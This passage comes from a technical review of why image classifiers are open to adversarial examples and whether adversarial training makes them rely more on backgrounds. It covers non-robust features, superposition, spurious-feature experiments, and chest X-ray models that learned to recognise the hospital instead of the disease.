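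The green background is a predictive shortcut, and the hidden patterns in the perturbations could be shortcuts too. The relabelling experiment can't show whether they are, because its training and test images come from the same collection. A pattern that helps on both might be the fine texture of a frog's skin or a trace of how people gathered the photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosophical paper from 2020, treats such features as useful for predicting the labels of natural data. It suggests that people may miss them because human eyesight isn't acute enough or because we can't grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. A pattern that people miss for either reason could still be appropriate for a model to use, though predicting labels well isn't enough to make it so.

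In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data but kept the ordinary training method. They started with an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced almost the same activations in the network's last internal layer as the training image did. This was meant to preserve the features that the robust network used and make all others useless for predicting the label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was 85.4% accurate on the normal test set and 48.2% accurate under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%, respectively. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, although the new network was still much less robust than the one used to make its training set, which was 82.5% accurate under the same attack.

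### Perturbations that exploit one network's quirks

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker does not need predictive patterns. An ordinary attack may pick them up by accident. If it turns a dog into an aeroplane, for example, it may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran tried to remove such traces by attacking one network while keeping ten others right. The ten had the same design and training data but started from different random values. If f is the attacked network, f₁ to f₁₀ are the others, y is the original class and t is the target, the attack looks for a perturbed image x′ that minimises

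L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y),

where L is the loss. The first term rewards fooling f, and the second rewards leaving the other networks' answers unchanged.

Nakkiran then tested a newly trained network on the perturbed images and repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed wrong labels. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.03.

| Measurement | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
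|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after relabelling, judged by correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after relabelling, judged by the fixed wrong labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

After training on Nakkiran's images, the network mostly learned the visible shapes and gave them the wrong names, as a person would expect from the labels. However, the second term of the formula may strengthen the visible signs of the original class, which would make those shapes easier to learn and could keep the network from learning a weak hidden pattern. The drop to 2.5% therefore does not prove that the perturbations contain no useful pattern. But the attack almost always fooled its intended target and almost never fooled a new network, so it must have exploited something peculiar to the target.

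The results for the ordinary attack also qualify the claims made for hidden patterns. The network trained on those images followed the visible shapes more often than the hidden patterns (40.4% to 23.7%). At an ℓ2 radius of 2.5, the order was reversed (27.3% to 33.2%). Engstrom and colleagues report that their own networks followed the hidden patterns more often. Which of the two a network follows more often seems to depend on the details of the attack and the training.

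Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to exploit. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple rule can resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. To memorise a wrong label, a network must give different answers to two nearly identical images, which seems to make it fragile.

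The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ilyas and colleagues had already written that adversarial examples might have other causes, and Nakkiran concludes that standard attacks find features but that bugs are also abundant. Engstrom and colleagues reply that fixing the bugs would not end the problem as long as useful non-robust features remain. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations fit a pattern in their own results. Among the five network designs they had trained on relabelled images, those that learned most were also the ones that the original adversarial examples fooled most often.

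Nakkiran's objection to their definition is harder to answer. Given any robust feature, one can construct another that has the same values on all natural data but varies erratically just outside it. By their definition, the second feature is useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features and having them doesn't distinguish one dataset from another. The evidence for predictive hidden patterns therefore comes from the relabelling experiment rather than from the definition.

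### Features that overlap

A network might also be open to attack even when every feature it stores is appropriate. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. A layer of n neurons produces n numbers, which form a point in n-dimensional space, and each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. Only n directions can be at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others. This works well when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom appear together.

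Take three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the overlap between any two is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the strengths of the features in an image. When the network reads the first feature, it gets

a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃.

If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network can recover the right values by setting negative readings to zero.

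Suppose the first feature is a dog's ears, the other two are wheels and windows, and the network labels an image "dog" when its reading for ears is above 0.5. In one photograph, the ears have strength 0.8 and the other features are absent. An attacker adds faint traces of wheels and windows, each at strength 0.35. Either trace alone would lower the reading to 0.625, which is still above the threshold. Together they lower it to 0.45, and the network no longer labels the image "dog". A network with a separate dimension for each feature would still give a reading of 0.8, because the ears have not changed. With more features, each trace can be fainter. If 100 other features each had an overlap of −0.1 with the ears, raising them all by 0.04 would lower the reading by 0.4.

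Elhage and colleagues tested how superposition affects adversarial vulnerability in networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They varied how sparse the features were, which controls how much superposition forms, and calculated damaging perturbations of up to a tenth of the average size of an input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. They warned that it was very unclear how far results from toy models would apply to real networks.

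*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, August 2025) extended this work. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, at different levels of sparsity. They then attacked the networks by following the gradient, as an attacker would with a real network. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Changing sparsity also changes the inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the effect look smaller. They also tested the effect of adversarial training and found that, at a given sparsity, it led networks to pack in fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

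For a realistic test, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, a common image network, that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several radii. Nobody can count a real network's features directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's output using a small number of learned features. The autoencoders reproduced the outputs of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also activated more features than clean images did, with the average in the network's last main stage rising from 126 to 351 under projected gradient descent.

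For toy networks, there is causal evidence that superposition affects robustness and that robustness affects superposition. For ResNet18, there is causal evidence only for the second effect, and it relies on reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes is a different measure from the one used in the toy networks. The ResNet18 result also fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, fewer features remain, and these should be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct.

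*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) introduces a task in which the correct answer can be checked after every attack. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network must pass the evidence through a narrow layer before it answers. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation radius produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. With the layer's width fixed, accuracy under attack fell as the number of classes grew.

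They also derived the most damaging perturbation from the network's geometry and compared it with the ones that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, ranged from 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence that overlap was the cause than it looks. The network was linear, so the gradient points in the most damaging direction whether or not any features overlap, and a method that follows the gradient should find it. The experiment with the wider layer provides better evidence.

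Overlap could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% did.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a more realistic kind of image network. They measured how much each attack pushed the scores of classes other than the original and the target, and compared this with the overlaps in the final layer. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29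 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These experiments extend to realistic networks, but they explain what form the attacks take better than why they succeed. The narrowest layer also reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional layer. Attacks still succeeded in the networks with ten dimensions, where overlap in the final layer explained little about the attacks. They may have exploited features that overlap in earlier layers, which the main experiments did not measure, or they may have had another cause. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

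Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against a simple link between the two. They used a sparse autoencoder to calculate each feature's share pᵢ of a layer's total activation, and then an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower this measure. It did on complex tasks or in networks with little capacity. On simple tasks, however, networks with spare capacity became more robust while their effective number of features rose. Some version of the superposition account could still be correct, because the number of features does not show how they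 are arranged. Gorton and Lewis had already found that networks with the same amount of superposition can differ in robustness.

### Whether an attack reveals a wrong concept

When a perturbation fools a network, Mangal and colleagues infer that the network has learned an ill-conceived concept, because they consider the perturbation meaningless. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, many perturbations are not meaningless, because they change a pattern that predicts the label. The network is still unsound under Mangal and colleagues' definition, since people would not recognise the pattern as appropriate. But if the pattern is the fine texture of an animal's fur, someone who counts any property of the animal as appropriate could call the network sound even though an attacker can fool it. If the pattern is a trace of the camera, the network is using a shortcut and the inference is correct.

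Nakkiran's black and white squares are easier to reconcile with the claim that soundness requires robustness. A network that changes its answer because of pixel noise is responding to something irrelevant, so it fails the causal test of soundness. But it is misleading to say that the network learned the wrong concept, because it had learned to tell black from white before it began memorising label errors. Its developer should correct the labels or stop training earlier rather than look for a missing concept.

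In the example with the ears, the network is also unsound by the causal test, because wheels and windows affect its reading for ears. The task used by Stevinson and colleagues is harder to judge, because every number in the input is evidence for some class, so the network has no inappropriate features to use. The perturbations slightly change the appropriate features without changing which class has the most evidence, and the network gets the comparison wrong. The network again uses the right features but measures them badly, so it is unsound only if soundness covers such errors.

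Comparing the accounts directly would require reducing the overlap between features in a realistic network without changing its training data or its accuracy on ordinary images. If overlap is the main cause of vulnerability, the network should become much more robust. If predictive patterns in the data are the main cause, it should remain vulnerable, and its adversarial examples should still fool other networks and teach a new one to classify ordinary images. If accidents of training are the main cause, cleaner labels and less memorisation should improve robustness more than reducing overlap would. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no method for controlling superposition in real networks, so they could not run this experiment.

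It would also leave open whether the hidden patterns are appropriate. A simpler experiment would help answer this by repeating the relabelling procedure but testing the new classifier on photographs of the same kinds of object from a different source. If the classifier remained accurate, the patterns would be more likely to belong to the objects themselves. If its accuracy fell to chance while a classifier trained on correct labels still did well, the patterns were probably specific to the original collection.

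## Adversarially trained image classifiers that rely on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that many of the adversarially trained networks they tested relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did. If attackers mainly exploit features unrelated to the object in a photograph, adversarial training should instead make a network rely more on the object. Reliance on backgrounds increased strongly when training used perturbations limited in the ℓ2 norm and much less when it used the ℓ∞ norm. They explain the difference with a simple linear model.

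### Why an attacker can push a model towards a spurious feature

The linear model predicts a number Y from a list of features X by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. This prediction is written ⟨X, θ⟩, where θ is the list of weights. Y depends only on the core features and some random noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but carry no further information about Y.

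An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the features, with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. This changes the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩, which can be as large as ε‖θ‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Mathematicians call ‖θ‖q the dual norm. The worst-case loss on one input is therefore

(|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖q)².

The first term is the model's ordinary error, and the second is the most the attacker can add to it. Under an ℓ2 attack, q is 2 and the added error depends on the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Under an ℓ∞ attack, q is 1 and the added error depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

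An example with one core feature X₁ and one spurious feature X₂ shows why this matters. Let Y = X₁, where X₁ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the training data X₂ = X₁, so any two weights that add up to 1 predict Y perfectly on unaltered data. Now suppose an attacker can make an ℓ2 perturbation of radius 0.5. With weights (1, 0), the attacker can put the whole perturbation on X₁ and move the prediction by 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. The weights (0.5, 0.5) have a norm of about 0.71, so the best attack, which splits the perturbation equally between the features, moves the prediction by only about 0.35 and gives a squared error of 0.125. No other pair of weights gives a lower error under attack, so adversarial training puts half the weight on the spurious feature.

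This makes the model less accurate when the correlation no longer holds. If X₂ becomes independent of X₁ but keeps its variance of 1, the squared error without any attack rises from 0 to 0.5 for the weights (0.5, 0.5) and stays at 0 for (1, 0).

Because X₂ is an exact copy of X₁ in this example, ordinary training doesn't favour the core feature either. If X₂ is instead X₁ plus a little noise with a variance of 0.01, ordinary training favours (1, 0), which has no error, over (0.5, 0.5), which has an error of 0.0025. Under the ℓ2 attack, (0.5, 0.5) still has a much lower average error, 0.156 against 0.25, so the attack alone is enough to make the spurious feature worth using.

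An ℓ∞ attacker can move both features by 0.5 at once, so spreading the weight gives no protection. With an exact copy, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have a worst-case squared error of 0.25. With the slightly noisy copy, (1, 0) has the lower error. But if the spurious feature is larger, say X₂ = 3X₁, a weight of 1/3 on X₂ alone predicts Y perfectly without an attack and has a worst-case squared error of (0.5/3)², or about 0.03, so adversarial training puts all the weight on X₂. If X₂ then becomes independent of X₁ with the same variance as before, the squared error without an attack rises to 2, twice that of a model that always predicts 0. The large marker in the invented example at the start had the same advantage, since the attacker could not move it far enough to matter.

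Moayeri and colleagues calculated the best weights for a version with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with the attack radius. For ℓ1 attacks, which favour equal weights on all features, this share levels off at 60%, the proportion of features that are spurious. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model used the spurious features only after the researchers scaled them up. The researchers also compared models that could use every feature with models restricted to the core ones. On unaltered data from the training distribution, either kind could have the lower loss, but when the researchers broke the correlations, the unrestricted models always degraded more.

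The linear model assumes that the core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. This is reasonable for an animal and its background, which occupy different pixels, but less so for the colour of a whole picture. The analysis also assumes unlimited training data. It shows that adversarial training can reward reliance on spurious features, but not how much this happens in networks trained on photographs.

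### How to measure reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained networks and two ordinary ones, all ResNet18s or larger ResNet50s trained on ImageNet. The adversarially trained networks of each size covered five ℓ2 radii, from 0.25 to 5, and five ℓ∞ radii, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The tests used five datasets that separate the object from its surroundings in different ways.

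ImageNet-9 has nine broad image classes and includes test sets in which objects are pasted onto new backgrounds. In one set, each new background comes from another picture of the same class, and in another it comes from a picture chosen at random. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background rather than of pasting.

The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of birds with photographs of places, and a classifier must tell land birds from water birds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. Half the test images show a land bird over water or a water bird over land. The researchers kept each network's internal features fixed and trained only a new final layer for this task. They then compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

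RIVAL10 groups twenty ImageNet classes into ten and includes an outline of each object, so testers can add noise to the object or the background alone. If a network is right on 90% of clean images, 80% of images with noisy backgrounds and 50% of images with noisy objects, its accuracy drops by 10 points in one case and 40 in the other, which suggests that it relies mainly on the object. The score used with RIVAL10 is the difference between the two drops, adjusted for how well the network copes with noise in general. Without this adjustment, a network that resists all noise would appear to depend on neither the object nor the background.

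They used a similar measure on Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks core and spurious regions across ImageNet. To make the smaller original version, described in *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) took the internal features that mattered most to an adversarially trained ResNet50 in each of 232 classes, and asked people whether each feature responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. People judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious. Singla and Feizi then used maps of where each feature was active as masks. When they added noise to the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters, an ordinary ResNet50 lost about 42 percentage points of accuracy. Across the ordinary networks they tested, noise on spurious regions did about as much damage as noise on core regions, so ordinary training does not provide a sound baseline.

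The last dataset, ObjectNet, contains photographs people took of household objects in their homes, often from odd angles. Moayeri and colleagues compared accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other damage to ImageNet pictures but leaves each object in its usual setting.

### Results for twenty networks

The table compares the adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same size.

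| Dataset | Networks trained with ℓ2 perturbations | Networks trained with ℓ∞ perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 lost more accuracy from misleading backgrounds | 5 of 10 lost more |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 lost more accuracy from mismatched backgrounds | 6 of 10 lost more |
| RIVAL10 | Relied less on the object as the radius grew | Relied less on the object |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Relied less on core regions as the radius grew | No such decline |
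| ObjectNet | Kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy | Kept a smaller share |

The results for ℓ2 training are consistent across all five datasets. On ImageNet-9, the ResNet50 trained at radius 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when backgrounds were randomised, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50. For ℓ∞ training, the counts of five and six out of ten are what we would expect if it had no consistent effect. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the ℓ∞ results differ between RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M because of the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a smaller change to a background may be enough to associate it with the wrong class, so the spurious features are effectively smaller. This fits the linear model, but they present it as a conjecture.

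The ObjectNet result is the hardest to interpret. Unusual angles change how the object looks, so a larger drop in accuracy need not come from the background. Moayeri and colleagues corrected for the lower accuracy of adversarially trained networks by dividing accuracy on the new data by accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio stayed roughly constant on ImageNet-C and fell on ObjectNet. However, less accurate networks of any kind might lose a larger share of their accuracy on harder pictures. A fairer comparison would use networks of nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, such as the ordinary ResNet18 (69.8%) and the ResNet50 trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 (69.1%).

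The Waterbirds result also needs careful interpretation, because each network got a new final layer trained on data in which backgrounds were highly predictive. The result shows that this layer relied more on the background when only robust features were available. This may be because adversarial training discards fine details of a bird, such as feather patterns, which small perturbations can disguise, but keeps coarse features of a scene. A network that lost such details would become more robust but less conceptually sound.

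Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests on ten adversarially trained Wide ResNet50s, which have more features per layer, and on five other types of network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3. The results were broadly similar, except that some Wide ResNets trained with ℓ∞ perturbations seemed to rely on backgrounds less than the ordinary one did. The linear model does not explain this exception.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), collected 75 unedited photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes that contain a spurious feature of the class but not the object itself, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. They measured how well a network's score for the class separated these images from photographs of the object, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is random guessing. Two adversarially trained ResNet50s reached 0.630 and 0.651, while three ordinary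 networks trained on the same 1,000 classes reached between 0.803 and 0.882.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of adversarial training. The ordinary networks had more modern designs and classified 81% to 87% of ImageNet images correctly, against about 58% for the robust ones. Neuhaus and colleagues had also used one of the robust networks to find the images, which would favour images it misclassifies. They did not use the other robust network for this, and it scored almost as badly, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference unless robust networks share the same weaknesses.

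### Shortcuts that make a network harder to fool

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the link in the other direction, by adding a shortcut to the data and measuring robustness. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that most pictures in five classes were redder and most in the other five were greener. They trained networks on these images without adversarial training, varying how reliably the tint indicated the class. The attacked test images had the same relation between tint and class as the training images.

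A more reliable tint led to higher accuracy under attack. The difference in accuracy between the most and least reliable tints was up to four times as large under attack as on unaltered images. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a common ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is about 0.03. An attacker with that radius cannot remove the tint, so it still rules out half the classes.

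They found the same pattern with brightness instead of colour, and with the backgrounds in ImageNet-9. When backgrounds matched the class in both training and testing, accuracy under attack almost always improved more than ordinary accuracy. These experiments are consistent with the evidence that some spurious features make networks vulnerable, because a faint trace of a particular camera is much easier to alter than a whole background. But a developer can't conclude from a network's improved robustness that it relies less on shortcuts, because it may now rely on a larger one.

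### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results of ℓ∞ training. In their model, a core feature always agrees with the label, and a spurious feature agrees with it in a proportion ζ of training cases. Each feature forms two bell-shaped clusters. They measure a feature's separability by the distance between its clusters relative to their spread.

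Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change whenever the network does. Wang and colleagues therefore use two stages. They fit a linear classifier to clean data, then perturb the training data once to mislead that classifier and fit a new one to the perturbed data. They test both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

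This invented example simplifies their procedure. Each measurement varies around its cluster's centre with a standard deviation of 1. The core clusters are centred at plus and minus the core size, and the spurious ones at plus and minus the spurious size. The classifier weights each measurement by its average in the direction of the label, divided by its variance. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 reduces both averages by 0.1. An ℓ2 attack of radius 0.14, which Wang and colleagues would treat as equivalent, reduces the average of the more heavily weighted measurement by more than the other. The table shows the weight of the spurious measurement divided by that of the core measurement, before the attack and after refitting.

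| Core size | Spurious size | Spurious feature agrees with label | Relative weight before | After ℓ∞ attack | After ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 0.286 | 0.254 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 1 | 95% | 0.252 | 0.232 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 3 | 95% | 0.996 | 1.066 | 1.066 |

Subtracting the same amount from two signals removes a larger fraction of the smaller one. When the spurious feature agrees with the label in 75% of cases, its average is only 0.5, because the cases that disagree cancel some of those that agree. The ℓ∞ attack removes a fifth of this signal but only a tenth of the core signal, so the new classifier relies more on the core feature. When the spurious feature is large and reliable, its average is 2.7, so the attack removes a larger fraction of the core signal.

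Wang and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusions. When the correlation is moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature over a wide range of separabilities. When the correlation is very strong, they do so only if the core feature is easier to separate. If the spurious feature is easier to separate and the correlation is strong, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations make the classifier generalise worse. Wang and colleagues find no consistent benefit from ℓ2 perturbations.

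These results could explain why ℓ∞ training increased reliance on backgrounds in some of the networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested and reduced it in others. Nobody can yet check this directly, because there is no good way to measure how separable a background is in real photographs. Wang and colleagues tested their theory only with linear classifiers on synthetic data, although the pattern held when they used standard adversarial training instead of the two-stage procedure. Their calculations also give every feature the same spread, so a more separable feature is also a larger one. The calculations therefore can't show whether separability matters apart from size, which Moayeri and colleagues had already identified as a factor.

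### Evidence that adversarial training helps

Adversarial training can also produce more useful features. Moayeri and colleagues tested networks that Salman and colleagues released in 2020 with a paper on transfer learning, in which developers reuse a trained network's features for a new task. According to Moayeri and colleagues, the paper found that robust features gave better accuracy on new tasks than ordinary features, even though the robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet.

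The same networks can therefore transfer better and rely more on backgrounds. In transfer learning, developers adapt a network using labelled examples of the new task, then test it on data from the same source. If backgrounds are predictive in that data, a network that represents backgrounds well will benefit. In a test of out-of-distribution generalisation, developers do not adapt the network to the new data.

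The effect of adversarial training also depends on the radius and the type of network. *RobustART* (2021) reports that mild adversarial training (ℓ∞ radius 0.5/255) improved accuracy on clean ImageNet images for transformers and for MLP-Mixers, a simpler design that mixes information across the whole image. It reduced accuracy for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. ResNets are convolutional, so the results of the experiments on backgrounds may not apply to transformers. But higher accuracy on clean ImageNet images is not evidence that a model relies less on backgrounds, because those images still have their usual backgrounds.

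Another argument for adversarial training is that it brings networks closer to human vision. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite several studies in which images designed to change a robust network's output also changed what people saw. To test whether robust networks and people draw the same boundaries between classes, they used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. One classifier might label a picture "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

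Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it and another classifier disagree. The average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers and a person must agree with exactly one of them. The result shows only that none of the four was much closer to people than the others.

The results for seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This suggests that robust networks share some, but not all, of our criteria. These figures do not show whether adversarial training brought the networks closer to people, which would require a comparison with ordinary networks on the same pictures.

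### How much robustness the training buys

The drawbacks of adversarial training have to be weighed against what it achieves. RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench with ordinary ones. For each category, the table gives the model with the highest accuracy under attack and the best ordinary model on the same dataset. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

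| Dataset and radius | Best accuracy under attack | Same model on unaltered images | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so better models may exist elsewhere. The accuracies measured under attack are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

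Adversarial training makes classifiers much more robust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all models trained without it to below 10%. But the best ImageNet model on RobustBench still misclassifies 38% of images when an attacker can change each pixel value by less than 2% of its range.

The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often have better designs or more training data. Bunzel therefore also compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate for ImageNet and 17.5 points less accurate for CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, the average difference was 7.6 points for the ℓ∞ models and 3.5 for the ℓ2 models.

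These figures don't measure how much more accuracy the models would lose by relying on backgrounds, because the test images come from the same collections as the training images. The ImageNet ranking also uses ℓ∞ attacks, for which the evidence about backgrounds is mixed, and its leading models are far more accurate than the ResNets that Moayeri and colleagues tested. Developers who want to use one of these models should therefore test whether it relies on backgrounds. This is fairly easy with ImageNet-9, because they don't have to retrain the model. They only have to match its 1,000 classes to the nine broad ones and compare its accuracy on the two sets of backgrounds.

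## Medical image models that score well on the wrong evidence

A tester who suspects that an animal classifier relies on backgrounds can paste the animal onto a different background. Chest X-rays are harder to check, because the spurious features may be marks that doctors ignore or invisible differences between machines. Two older studies showed how models can get excellent test results by relying on such features. Researchers have since found a related problem in general-purpose AI models that answer medical questions about images.

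### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals. They had 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%).

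They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They used the Indiana images only as an external test set for these models.

| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
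| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it was about as good as a model trained there alone. Its advantage came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. If we pick one pneumonia case and one other image at random, the pneumonia case is therefore from Mount Sinai and the other image from the NIH about 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and a rule that uses only the hospital can do no better than chance. Such a rule should have an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for one that ignored the images and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate.

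The researchers trained a network to identify the hospital from the image. It misclassified 12 of 22,062 NIH test images and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping it out would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

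The same problem can occur with data from a single hospital. Another network identified without error whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

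These results show that the clue was available, but not that the pneumonia detectors used it. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5% overall had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on pooled test set | AUC in Indiana |
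|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models scored on the pooled test set, which is good evidence that they used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that they became worse at reading X-rays from elsewhere is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for its results overlap. In the first comparison, the model trained on both natural datasets scored highest of the three on the Indiana data. Its pooled score of 0.931 exaggerated how good it was, but training on both datasets may still have helped.

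### COVID-19 detectors and their training data

The hospital was a strong but imperfect clue to the label in the pneumonia data, whereas in many early datasets for detecting COVID-19, the source of an image fully determined its label, because developers took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative ones from another.

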